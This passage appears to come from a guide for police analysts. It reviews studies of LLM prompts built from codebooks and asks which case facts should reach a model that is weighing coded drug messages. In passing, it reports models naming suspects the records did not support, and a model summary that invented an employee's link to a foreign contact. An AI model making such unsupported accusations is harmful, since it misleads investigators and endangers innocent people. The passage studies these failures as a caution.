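In the most thorough test, *Much Ado about Prompting*, the economists Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned three codebooks for laboratory games into prompts. Players in these games exchange messages before they make a decision. The first codebook sorts 1,494 statements from a game about contributing to a common pot into promises and empty talk. The other two sort messages by how many steps of strategic reasoning they show, following a theory called level-k. A level-0 player does not reason about the other players, and each higher-level player chooses the best response to players one level below. One of the two covers 493 messages from a voting game, and the other 851 messages from games in which players try to coordinate their choices.

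Çelebi and Penczynski divided the codebooks into category instructions, a description of the game, the theory (for the level-k tasks only) and worked examples. They varied these parts independently, so a prompt could contain the full theory but nothing about the game. They tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. All four models came out in February or March 2026. The experiments took about 703,000 requests.

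The shortest prompts had one sentence about the categories, such as an instruction to classify the player's strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The full prompts had the codebook's instructions, usually 6 to 15 points per category, and a description of the game and the theory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the short prompt, the full prompt, and the full prompt plus worked examples.

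| Model | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 → 88.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 → 84.0 | 49.6 → 81.0 → 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 → 72.0 | 52.5 → 70.2 → 78.3 | 53.1 → 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 → 86.7 | 50.1 → 83.0 → 83.6 | 43.6 → 74.6 → 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 → 78.5 | 53.1 → 70.8 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 → 68.2 |

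Çelebi and Penczynski summarise the last figures as 82–88% agreement with humans across the four models. That range fits only GPT 5.4, since agreement falls as low as 68% among the other three.

#### Recognising a category or learning it

Full instructions added one point to GPT 5.4's score on promises and 34 points to its score on the voting game. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that promises appear so often in training text that the word alone is enough for a model to recognise one, which makes this a "recognition-heavy" task. The voting game relies on level-k, a technical idea from one branch of economics. They call this task "learning-heavy" because "level 2" means little without a definition, so the model has to learn the category from the prompt. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation that their analysis could explain on promises, while the category instructions alone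 accounted for 58% on the voting game.

An investigator will have both kinds of task. "Does this message contain a threat?" is probably closer to the promise task. "Which of our unit's five reliability grades should this report get?" is closer to level-k, because only the unit's manual defines what a grade of 3 means.

On promises, adding worked examples raised GPT 5.4's score by 14 points after the full instructions had done almost nothing, and the large Qwen model gained over 20 points. If the model could already identify promises, the examples should have helped little. It may have had the general concept of a promise but not the line these annotators drew between a promise and a vague statement of intent. The examples may also have helped because the promise codebook had more of them, with 21 for two categories, against 13 for four levels in the voting game and 5 for six levels in the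 coordination games. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but under either one, examples are worth including even when the category name is familiar.

#### What can stand in for missing instructions

Some parts of a codebook overlap. When the category instructions for the voting game were only a sentence long, adding only the theory improved accuracy considerably. Adding only the game description had little effect or even lowered accuracy, but the description helped when the theory was included too. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that the theory defines the levels and the game description shows what they look like in practice. With the full category instructions, neither made much difference to the large models.

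Examples can also replace a lot of explanation. Adding them to the one-line prompt raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 17 points on promises, 37 on the voting game and 20 on the coordination games. Adding the rest of the codebook as well gave no further improvement on the first two tasks, but it raised accuracy by another 12 points on the coordination games, which had only five examples.

Letting the model reason at length before answering was a much less dependable substitute. For GPT 5.4, the change in percentage points was:

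| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt, reasoning switched on | +9.5 | −11.5 | +19.7 |
| Full prompt, reasoning switched on | −1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |

The drop on the voting game makes sense if the model was reasoning carefully from a wrong idea of the levels. On the coordination games, reasoning helped a lot, but the model still scored about 12 points lower than it did with the full prompt and no reasoning. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning cannot replace a codebook's content.

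Their promise results don't fit that conclusion well. GPT 5.4 scored about 83% with one line of instructions and reasoning, but with the full instructions it scored about 74% without reasoning and 73% with it. The long definition seems to have cancelled the benefit of reasoning. The three other models gained 6 to 9 points on promises when they reasoned over the full instructions, so it is safest to try both settings on items with known answers.

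#### Surplus detail and surface wording

On the strategic tasks, the smaller models scored 16 to 26 points higher with the full prompt than with the one-line prompt. On the voting game, however, they did best with full instructions and the background cut to about a quarter of its length, and the complete background lowered their accuracy. An analyst who runs a small model on a police computer, perhaps because the evidence may not leave the building, should therefore test a shortened codebook as well as the full one. Large models can also do worse with the full text, as the bigger Qwen model lost four points on promises when it got it.

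Çelebi and Penczynski also presented the same content in five layouts, from headed lists to plain text. With the full prompt, only 2 of 48 comparisons with the standard layout showed a significant difference. With the one-line prompt, 12 did, but eight of these showed improved accuracy and four showed reduced accuracy. With the full prompt, telling the model that it was an expert, such as a behavioural economist, never made a significant difference by itself. A sentence naming the game helped GPT 5.4 by about three points on two of the tasks.

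Other changes to the prompt had just as little effect. Translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point when the prompt had no examples. GPT 5.4 did about as well with the raw codebook, including its notes on payment and software, as with the cleaned version. Making the prompt up to 275% longer with relevant or irrelevant words did not significantly change the model's performance.

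These results seem to settle much of the dispute about prompt sensitivity in favour of working on the codebook more than the phrasing, although here too steady accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which compares only how many answers a change corrects with how many it spoils. It would detect no difference if a new layout corrected 40 of the 493 voting messages and spoiled 40 others. Their threshold was also strict (p < 0.001), so a layout that corrected 50 messages and spoiled 25 would raise accuracy by five percentage points and still not count as significant. The experiment therefore shows only that no layout is reliably better.

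#### Agreement on the easier items

In all these figures, a correct answer is one that matches the classification two human annotators agreed on. Çelebi and Penczynski dropped the items on which the annotators disagreed, which gives a clear standard but removes the messages that people found hardest to classify. There must have been many of these for promises, since the annotators' agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. An investigator can't discard ambiguous messages, which are often the ones that most need interpreting.

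Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that the texts are unusually easy in other ways. Players in a laboratory game write about a few possible moves with known payoffs, so their vocabulary is narrow. The researchers designed the games, so they could describe the entire situation in the prompt, which nobody can do for a drug network. The researchers' codebooks are also better than most because their categories are based on a formal theory. Prompt wording may matter more with a sparser codebook.

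### Rules and expert knowledge in other fields

The Spinal Instability Neoplastic Score, which estimates how unstable a tumour has made the spine, is a simple example of a learning-heavy task. The doctor assigns points for six features, including the tumour's location, the patient's pain and the collapse of a vertebra, and adds them up. A total of 0 to 6 means stable, 7 to 12 potentially unstable, and 13 to 18 unstable. *In-context learning enables large language models to achieve human-level performance* (Russe, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 test of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 invented scan reports. When the prompt only named the score, the models chose the right category for 26% to 63% of the reports. Always answering "potentially unstable" would have been right for 67%. Most errors overstated the danger, often because the models reacted to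 a word like "collapse" and overlooked a qualification.

With the scoring rules in the prompt, the models got 96% to 98% of the categories right, about as many as the human specialists. The rules may not account for all of this accuracy, because Russe and colleagues also had the models explain the points for each feature and automated the calculation of the total. They also made sure that every report mentioned all six features, which real reports often don't.

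#### Knowledge about a kind of evidence

In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o act as a juror 5,600 times in a criminal case that, unlike the spinal score, has no right answers to compare with. A masked robber fires a shot into the floor of a shop, and two days later the police take a handgun of the same calibre from the defendant at a traffic stop. A firearms examiner compares the bullets and testifies. The researchers gave the testimony one of seven conclusions, from "inconclusive" to a firm identification, and in half of the prompts a defence lawyer then questioned the method. Half of the prompts began with material from a 2016 report by the US president's science advisers, who had found that firearm comparison lacked adequate scientific validation.

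The model returned 524 guilty verdicts in 2,800 trials without the report, and only one with it. It clearly became more cautious, but we can't tell from the verdicts whether it became more accurate, because the case doesn't establish who fired the gun.

The report doesn't settle the verdict by itself. It puts the rate of false matches at no more than about 1 in 46, based on the one suitable study found. If we generously assume that examiners also recognise every true match, a reported match is at least 46 times as likely when the gun is the right one as when it is not. With a likelihood ratio of 46, if the other evidence gives a 1% probability that the gun is the right one, a reported match raises it to about 32%. If the other evidence gives 50%, the match raises it to about 98%. A juror who understood the report perfectly could therefore acquit in the first case and convict in the second.

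Some of the results look more like general scepticism than careful weighing. The report lowered the model's estimate of how likely it was that the defendant had fired the gun, even when the examiner's finding was inconclusive and so there was no match to discount. The lawyer's questions alone had nearly the same effect on verdicts as the report, with 4 guilty verdicts in trials with the questions and 521 in trials without them. The model's assigned role also changed, from juror in the prompt without the report to "expert juror" in the prompt with it.

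Pompedda and colleagues measured correctness in a separate quiz of 90 true-or-false questions about the report's contents. GPT-4o got 55.6% right without the report, which is close to guessing, and 93.3% with it. The higher score shows that the model could find facts in a document in its prompt, but not whether it gave those facts the right weight in a trial.

### When answers don't follow the explanation

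A model may need an explanation of a word in the evidence as well as of the category. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models judged whether requests to a chatbot were unsafe under a written policy. One set of 194 English requests contained slang or references from after July 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model flags harmless requests or misses unsafe ones.

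A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%, though one model gained 0.09 and another did slightly worse. On a second set, of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent improvement, and the judges kept their verdicts on over 70% of the requests. Some of those verdicts had no reason to change, because the judges probably knew many of the terms already, only about half of the requests needed local knowledge, and a verdict that was already correct should stay the same.

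Explanations changed verdicts most often when the request contained rare words. This is a concern for coded messages such as "Two white shirts, same place", because "white" and "shirt" are very common words. In one encouraging case, an explanation changed 38% of the verdicts on a sentence that used "LeBron" as sexual slang, but that sentence made little sense if "LeBron" meant the basketball player. The message about shirts makes perfect sense when read literally, so the glossary may be less likely to change how the model interprets it.

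#### New definitions for familiar names

Alloula and colleagues found a clearer failure when they changed the policy. Under one new version, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe. Following these definitions would have changed over 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges also scored about the same with the original policy as with no policy, which suggests that they had been applying a standard learned in training. Nobody could have noticed this while that standard agreed with the written policy.

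The category names seem to be part of the problem. When the prompt asked for "category 1" or "category 2" and never mentioned safety, the judges followed the changed definitions more than twice as well on the multilingual requests. Their accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets but fell by 19 points in one of the other two, so neutral names are worth testing but may not help in every case.

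In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the definitions in its prompt. They swapped the definitions between categories, for example putting the definition of a rally under the name "march", and checked whether the answers followed the name or the definition. In news reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the original meaning of the name in 56% of cases and the definition in the prompt in only 11%. Training it further on correctly labelled examples made it more accurate under the normal codebook, but also more likely to follow the names' original meanings. The model followed the new scheme much more often when the prompt included examples labelled according to the swapped definitions.

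Mistral-7B is far weaker than current models, and nobody would swap definitions like this in practice. But milder conflicts between a category's name and its definition are common. For example, a manual might define "drug deal" to include giving drugs away for free. A model that relies on the category's name instead of its definition will miss the gifts, but it may still score well overall because most deals involve money.

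Explaining the categories can improve accuracy even when the model doesn't apply the rules as written. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models classify political events under fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. With category names alone, the average F1 across the 15 categories was 0.46. Short definitions raised it to 0.57, and examples and rules for commonly confused categories raised it to 0.63. However, listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21% of the answers.

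This also weakens Çelebi and Penczynski's suggestion that an analyst can tell a prompt is detailed enough if its answers stay stable when the wording changes. Instability is a useful warning, but stable answers may only mean that the model is using the everyday meaning of the category's name and not the rest of the prompt.

### Turning a codebook into a prompt

Çelebi and Penczynski converted their codebooks in four steps: they filtered out irrelevant material, separated the parts, shortened them and assembled the prompts. They have put the original codebooks and every stage of the conversion online. The procedure needs a few additions for an investigation.

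1. Remove what only concerned the human annotators, such as payment, deadlines and software. Keep the definitions, rules and examples word for word.

2. Put the setting, the theory, the category rules and the examples in separate sections, so that each can be shortened or left out in a test. *Introducing HALC* (2025), a guide to this kind of conversion, advises the author to keep every part brief and avoid negations. Brevity matters more for small models.

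3. Write down what the original annotators knew but never recorded. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook on how politicians claim credit for summit results. Its trained coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, but outsiders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A model is in the outsiders' position. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to choose the cases that an expert should clarify.

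4. Compare each category's name with its definition. If the name suggests something narrower or broader, change it or try a neutral one.

5. State when to choose the leftover categories, such as "other" and "cannot tell". Definitions that only list what a category excludes tend to cause errors. In a 2024 study of police incident reports, *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, the prompt quoted the codebook's definitions verbatim, asked for supporting quotations and allowed the answer "inconclusive".

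6. Add worked examples for every category, including near misses. Check their labels carefully, because a mislabelled example can pull the answers away from a correct definition.

For the shirt message, the entry for option A might then read:

> A. The sender is trying to buy or sell an illegal drug. Choose A for an order, an offer or haggling over price or quantity, in plain words or in terms the glossary translates. Example: "can do 3 for 200, tonight only", in a conversation about pills. Choose C if the sender refuses an offer, jokes about drugs or mentions a past purchase. Example: "never buying from him again".

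7. Run the prompt on items that people have already labelled, and read the ones where the model disagrees. Tai and Li sort these disagreements by cause. The model may have broken a clear rule, the human label may be wrong, the codebook may be vague or contradictory, or the case may need a decision that the codebook's authors never made. They revise the wording only for the third cause, and only when the same fault appears in most of the five to ten cases they review for each pattern of error. A case of the fourth kind should go to whoever is responsible for the definition, since a prompt writer who settles it alone is changing what counts as a drug deal.

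8. Test the revised version on items that played no part in the revision. Tai and Li's revisions reduced the errors they were meant to fix in both of the codebooks they examined. Some of the improvements carried over to a second model and others did not, so a change of model calls for another test. *CALICO* (2026), a tool for this work, keeps each version of the prompt so that analysts can see which one produced a given set of labels.

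## Choosing which facts of the case to supply

The codebook entry for a drug sale can stay the same in every investigation, but the case file changes. It may hold the group's glossary, the rest of the conversation, the sender's job, an old conviction and the detective's theory. An analyst has to decide which of these to put in the prompt with a coded message such as "two white shirts, same place". Many investigators would include everything, because the message means little by itself, but many forensic scientists would hold some facts back, because even an irrelevant fact about the suspect can change how an examiner reads a piece of evidence. The two groups mostly have different facts in mind, and a short test can usually tell the two kinds of fact apart.

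### What the tests of case background measured

The obvious experiment is to give a model the same evidence with and without the case background and compare the answers. Most studies cited in favour of supplying background did not make this comparison.

The study closest to the shirt message is *Digital forensics in law enforcement* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used chat data from real criminal investigations. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Kim and colleagues took chat records from seized phones, masked the names and numbers, and searched for keywords such as "drugs". They kept about 40 lines of conversation on either side of each hit. Their prompt told the model to act as a forensic expert and repeated the instructions after the chat because Gemini tended to stop following them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and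 Claude 3.5 then judged, yes or no, whether each exchange was relevant to the case.

If the item under analysis is the message with the keyword, the 80 or so lines around it are case background. But Yin and colleagues describe no run in which the models saw the message without those lines, so their account can't show how much the lines helped. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 17 2025* (2025) lists the measures as precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant), recall (the share of relevant items that are flagged), F1 and the rate of invented content, but gives no values for them.

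The keyword search also limits what such a system can find. "Two white shirts, same place" contains no drug keyword, so it would reach the models only if one appeared within 40 lines of it.

#### Taking the slang away

In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a glossary. They collected 80 tweets about opioids that used ambiguous slang such as "smack" (heroin) or "blues" (oxycodone pills), and 80 tweets that used the same words with no drug meaning. They then replaced each slang term with a Pokémon name, so that no model could have learned the slang in training. They tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

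With the original slang, the models labelled 90% to 100% of the tweets correctly. With the invented slang, average accuracy fell to 78%, almost entirely because the models missed about four in ten of the tweets about opioids (average recall was 59%). They rarely mislabelled other tweets as being about opioids, so precision stayed at 98%. The invented slang was new to the models, so they must have identified the remaining opioid tweets from the rest of the text.

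This experiment measures how much worse models do when they don't know the slang. Carpenter and colleagues never gave the models a glossary, so the experiment doesn't measure how much one would help. The shirt message would probably be harder than their tweets, since it has only five words and none of them points to drugs.

People also miss things when they lack background. Carpenter, who labelled the tweets by hand, marked one that mentioned "actavis" as unrelated to opioids, and all four models disagreed. The company Actavis used to make a codeine cough syrup, the main ingredient of a drink called lean. After learning this, the researchers decided that the models were probably right.

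#### Choosing which messages the model sees

*DF-graph* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing which messages from a log to include in the prompt, and ran each one 30 times. The study asked GPT-4o to answer 35 questions about the logs, such as whether one person had shared an investment plan to mislead another. The logs came from five anonymised real cases, two public collections and a version of *Crime and Punishment* rewritten as chat.

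| How the system chose the messages | Exact match with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of 35 messages | 21.0% |
| Messages filtered by the type of question | 33.1% |
| Passages similar in meaning to the question | 40.5% |
| Messages similar to the question, plus their replies and neighbours, taken from a graph of the conversation | 57.2% |

The results suggest that it matters a great deal which messages reach the model, but all four methods change only the selection of messages, and none adds or removes outside facts about the case. The score of 21% is also oddly low, since Lee and colleagues define an exact match as the right yes-or-no answer, which random guessing would give about half the time. This suggests that many replies failed for some reason other than a misreading, perhaps because they didn't contain a plain "yes" or "no". If so, some of the improvement may come from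 better-formed answers.

A search for messages that resemble a question about a drug sale will tend to return messages that sound like drug sales and miss the one about a laundry bill. The graph adds replies and neighbouring messages, which should make such omissions less likely. However, it also includes links that GPT-4o inferred between messages, such as "supports" or "contradicts", so some of the background is the model's own earlier interpretation.

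#### Causes of death

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, took 118 published Chinese cases, removed the original experts' reasoning and conclusions, and gave everything else to GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with one standard prompt. Two senior pathologists found no significant difference in accuracy among the models' conclusions. The study had no run without the case history, so nobody can tell how far the history helped or misled the models.

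In one case, Gemini described scrapes on a dead person's thighs, knees and elbow as scalds from long immersion in hot water, although tissue samples ruled out scalding. The circumstances of the death may have led to this error, or the model may have fabricated the explanation. Running the same case without the circumstances would have helped show which was more likely.

The scoring might also reward reliance on the history. The pathologists compared each answer with the original experts' opinion, and those experts had presumably read the same file. If the history had misled them, a model that made the same mistake would have scored well.

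Fu and colleagues report factual errors in 25% to 32% of the four models' reports, or 21 to 27 reports per model. Those counts would be only 18% to 23% of 118, so the percentages seem to be based on about 85 reports per model.

### A test for each fact

The best argument for supplying case background is therefore a logical one, and it also shows which facts to leave out. It uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the message is under two hypotheses. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the sender is arranging a drug sale, $B$ that he is writing about clothes, $E$ the message and $I$ the background:

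$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid A, I)}{P(E \mid B, I)}$$

The ratio measures the strength of the message as evidence. To get from there to a conclusion, someone has to multiply it by the prior odds, meaning the odds of $A$ against $B$ before anyone has read the message:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{LR}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst who knows nothing about this group expects wording like "two white shirts" in 1 of 1,000 drug orders and in 1 of 1,000 messages about clothes. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the wording doesn't help the analyst tell whether the message is about drugs or clothes. The analyst then learns from the glossary that the group orders cocaine in these terms, and now expects such wording in 20 of 1,000 of the group's drug orders but still in only 1 of 1,000 messages about clothes. The likelihood ratio rises to 20.

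A previous conviction for dealing may raise the prior odds that a man is ordering cocaine, say from 1:9 to 1:1, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of his message. The conviction doesn't make a man who is ordering cocaine any more likely to call it "shirts".

| What the analyst knows besides the message | Odds before reading | Likelihood ratio | Odds after reading | Probability of a drug order |
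|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1:9 | 1 | 1:9 | 10% |
| The glossary | 1:9 | 20 | 20:9 | 69% |
| The conviction | 1:1 | 1 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Both | 1:1 | 20 | 20:1 | 95% |

To test a fact, an analyst can assume that the sender is ordering drugs and ask whether the fact changes how likely he is to use these words, then ask the same question assuming that he is writing about clothes. The fact is task-relevant if the answer is yes under either assumption. Otherwise it is task-irrelevant for this message, however much it matters to the case.

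In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, recommended that examiners rely only on task-relevant information. It defined this as information the examiner needs to draw a conclusion from the item being examined, using an accepted method.

| Fact | Does it change how expected the words are? | Supply it when weighing the message? |
|---|---|---|
| The group's glossary | Yes, if he is ordering drugs | Yes |
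| The lines before and after the message | Often, under either hypothesis | Yes |
| The sender works in a clothes shop | Yes, if he is writing about clothes | Yes |
| A conviction for dealing | Hardly | No |
| The detective thinks he is a dealer | No | No |
| Another member has confessed to selling cocaine | Only if the confession explains the words | Only the part that explains them |

The clothes shop example shows that task-relevant facts can favour the suspect. If people who sell clothes use such wording in 10 of 1,000 messages about clothes, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 2. A prompt that included the glossary but omitted the suspect's job would make the message look ten times as strong as it is.

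#### Counting the conviction twice

Suppose the analyst gives the model everything, including the conviction, and asks how strongly the message points to a drug sale. The correct answer is 20. But the conviction and the message together have moved the odds from 1:9 to 20:1, so a model that includes the conviction's effect in its answer might report 180. A prosecutor who reads the report also knows about the conviction and so starts at 1:1. Multiplying by 180 gives odds of 180:1, or a 1 in 181 chance that the message is innocent. The correct odds are 20:1, or a 1 in 21 chance.

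The error grows with every message. Suppose three unrelated messages have no value as evidence, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the model factors the conviction into its answer each time, it will report 9 for each message. Multiplying the three results gives 729, which turns prior odds of 1:1 into a 99.9% probability of guilt, only because the conviction is counted four times, once in the prior odds and once for each message.

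Using the conviction once is rational. If only the model combined the evidence and everyone accepted its final probability, the best answer would take every fact into account. But detectives, prosecutors and courts combine the evidence themselves, so they need to know what each piece adds. William Thompson, who studies law and psychology, describes a "criminalist's paradox" in which an examiner who uses the whole file may be right more often but make the court more likely to go wrong.

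This affects the wording of the question as well. The sample prompt for the shirt message asked which reading is most probable, and no reading is most probable until someone assumes prior odds. If the prompt doesn't supply them, the model has to use some unstated assumption. An analyst who only wants to know what the message adds could ask:

> First suppose the sender is arranging a drug sale. How likely would the sender be to write these words, given the glossary and the surrounding conversation?
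> Now suppose the sender is writing about clothes. How likely would the sender be to write them?
> Under which assumption are the words more likely, and is the difference slight, moderate or large? Quote the words that matter.

The prompt asks for a rough grade because a model's figure for a likelihood ratio would need the same checking as its percentages.

#### Why the prior odds need separate care

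The tweets that Carpenter and colleagues collected show how much the prior odds can matter. About 7% of those containing "fenty" concerned fentanyl, and most of the others were about a make-up brand. Only 0.5% of those containing "smack" concerned heroin. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort both sets. The percentages here treat tweets as unrelated if the human labeller was unsure about them.

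| | "fenty" | "smack" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opioid tweets that Gemini flagged | 37 of 37 (100%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Share of other tweets that Gemini flagged | 6 of 455 (1.3%) | 45 of 5,867 (0.8%) |
| Share of flagged tweets that concerned opioids | 37 of 43 (86%) | 27 of 72 (38%) |

Gemini had a lower false-alarm rate for "smack" than for "fenty", but most of the "smack" tweets it flagged were not clearly about heroin, because so few tweets in the collection were. Someone who had seen only the "fenty" results and assumed that a "smack" flag was 86% likely to be right would have been badly wrong. The odds that a message refers to a drug have to come from the collection being examined, such as a particular phone or group, and whoever sets them should record them where others can dispute them.

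#### Facts that are hard to sort

Some facts change both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. A dealer who has been to prison may be more careful to write in code, which might raise the expected rate of such wording from 20 in 1,000 drug orders to 25. That legitimately raises the likelihood ratio, but only to 25, not 180. If the court file from the old case also records that he used to call cocaine "shirts", the analyst can tell the model so without mentioning the conviction.

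A glossary can also let the conviction influence the analysis indirectly. If a detective decided that "shirt" meant a packet because the man was a known dealer, the translation only restates the existing suspicion, and a likelihood ratio of 20 is far too high. The glossary would be much better supported if the police had seized two one-gram packets an hour after an order for two shirts. Each entry should therefore include its source, and nobody should derive an entry from a message it will later help to interpret.

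### Why forensic scientists withhold facts

Experiments on human examiners suggest that irrelevant facts can change what they notice. This would be a worse problem than double counting, which a careful reader could correct for by asking what the examiner had known.

The best-known experiment involved only five fingerprint experts. In 2006 Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and two colleagues had them re-examine a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match about five years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints, and were told that this was the pair the FBI had mismatched after the Madrid train bombings. Only one still called it a match. Three said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. No comparison group re-examined the prints without the story, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency.

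In a larger experiment published in 2021, Nina Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital examiners from eight countries the same computer evidence. Some received only basic information about the case. Others learned that the suspect had confessed, that the suspect had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed the suspect. Examiners who had reason to think the suspect innocent recorded the fewest traces of evidence, and those who knew of a motive recorded the most. People who read an examiner's report can't correct for traces the examiner never recorded.

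Examiners given the same background also disagreed about what they saw and what it meant, and withholding the confession would not have prevented that. The 53 participants formed four groups of only about 13 each, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that background made a difference.

In 2020, Hilary Hamnett and Dror tested whether irrelevant details of a case affect toxicology, which looks more objective because much of the work is reading numbers from a machine. In their first experiment, such details affected how 58 participants interpreted the results of a quick screening test for opiates.

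The examiners in these experiments did not need the extra fact to do their task. A fingerprint has the same ridges whether or not the suspect confessed. The investigators' side relies on examples in which the background supplies the meaning. Lee and colleagues point to the order of messages and the interactions between speakers, and the Seoul prosecutors needed the stolen source code to understand an offhand remark about a program's colours. A prompt can include background like the source code and still leave out facts like the confession.

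The main disputes are about facts whose relevance is unclear. In 2021 Dror and colleagues gave 133 forensic pathologists the same medical findings about the death of a small child. Some read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and the others that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Those in the boyfriend group were more likely to call the death a homicide. Dror and colleagues considered these details medically irrelevant, but many pathologists objected that any proper death investigation includes finding out who was looking after the child.

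Which facts to supply depends partly on the question. The carer's identity hardly changes how probable a given fracture is after a blow or after a fall, so it has no place in an assessment of the fracture. A ruling of homicide or accident, however, is a conclusion about the whole case and requires prior odds. The pathologist can use the carer's identity in that ruling if sound figures support it, but the court must not count it again. The experiment changed the child's race and the carer together, so it can't show what the pathologists reacted to.

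Results from human examiners don't automatically apply to language models, but there is still some reason for caution. A model processes the conviction and the message in a single computation, so telling it to disregard the conviction is not the same as leaving the conviction out. Yin and colleagues mention a trial at a security firm in which a model's case summary included a made-up link between an employee and a foreign contact, based only on contextual cues in a harmless chat log. They don't name the firm or the model, or say how often this happened.

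### Finding leads and weighing evidence

A fact that should play no part in weighing a message may still be very useful for finding it. If an investigator has a million messages and a week to read them, it makes sense to start where the prior odds are highest. The conviction, the detective's theory and an informant's tip can all help identify where that is.

Yoo and Jeong (2026), in *LLM-based keyword augmentation for title-driven evidence selection*, built a tool in which an investigator enters a few keywords and some non-sensitive context about the case, and a ChatGPT model suggests more words to search for among file names. The evidence never leaves the police computer. Yoo and Jeong tested the keywords on 1,500 file names, 500 of them relevant, and GPT-4.1 gave the best balance of results. In a trial with 20 investigators, the expanded keywords helped the junior ones find significantly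 more. The trial compared searches with and without the model's keywords, so it didn't measure how much the case context added to the investigators' own words.

Background can do harm at this stage too. In Hamnett and Dror's second experiment, 53 participants chose which drugs to test for after a death. They tended to choose medicines if the dead person was old and street drugs if the person was young. This may be a sensible use of a limited budget, because age changes the odds. But a laboratory that follows this pattern will miss heroin use by pensioners, and its records will seem to confirm that pensioners don't take it. A search for leads should therefore include some material that the theory does not point to. For a suspect's phone, that might mean including a random sample of messages and asking for any that suggest an innocent explanation.

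Carpenter and colleagues prefer high recall to high precision when a model only filters posts for a person to review, since the reviewer can discard false alarms. They strongly oppose using their method to profile or prosecute individuals, and point out that anything a person posts may be untrue.

The analyst should reassess a lead before treating it as evidence. If the model flagged the shirt message partly because the prompt called the sender a dealer, the flag isn't independent support for the claim that he is one. The analyst should put the message into a new conversation, with the glossary and the surrounding lines but without the conviction or the earlier flag. In the old conversation, everything that guided the search is still part of the prompt. Fu and colleagues started a new chat for every case for a similar reason.

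This separation is harder to keep when models run the investigation themselves. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston &amp; KierstonBench*, tested 16 models on a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania, with about 125,000 residents and records from phone companies, banks, government offices and number-plate cameras. Each model received a question and some initial evidence, then chose which records to request. Most models gave names that the records did not support. A few of the strongest solved most tasks and declined to name anyone when the evidence was insufficient, though even they were sometimes misled by common deceptions and assumptions.

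In such a system the model chooses its own case background, and whatever led it to a suspect is normally still in its context when it decides whether the evidence is good enough. Semenov and Dorofeev did not test whether this contributed to the false identifications. One could test this by giving a second model only the relevant records, without explaining how the first model found them, and checking whether it identifies the same person.

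The second model doesn't need the number of messages searched, but the person reading its answer does. If one innocent message in 10,000 happens to look like a coded order, a million innocent messages will contain about 100 that do. Each may look convincing when an analyst reads it on its own with a glossary. The number searched doesn't change what "two white shirts" would mean in a drug order, but it affects the prior odds, which the reader can't set from a report that shows only the hits.

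## When facts the analysis needs are missing

Some facts are usually missing from the case file before an analyst chooses which ones to put in a prompt. The police may have only one of two phones, the sender may have deleted messages, and a keyword search keeps only the lines around each hit. The missing background is obvious when a prompt contains only "two white shirts, same place", but a file with a glossary and part of a conversation looks complete, so a reader has no reason to suspect that there was more.

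Suppose the file contains the group's glossary and three messages from one man: "two white shirts, same place", "pay cash" and "don't tell Marco". Read with the glossary, the messages look like an order for two grams of cocaine. But in another app, which the police did not search, the man also wrote "his collar size is 16" and "it's his leaving present, so keep the receipt". Everything in the file is genuine, but it is misleading without these other messages, which indicate that he was buying actual shirts.

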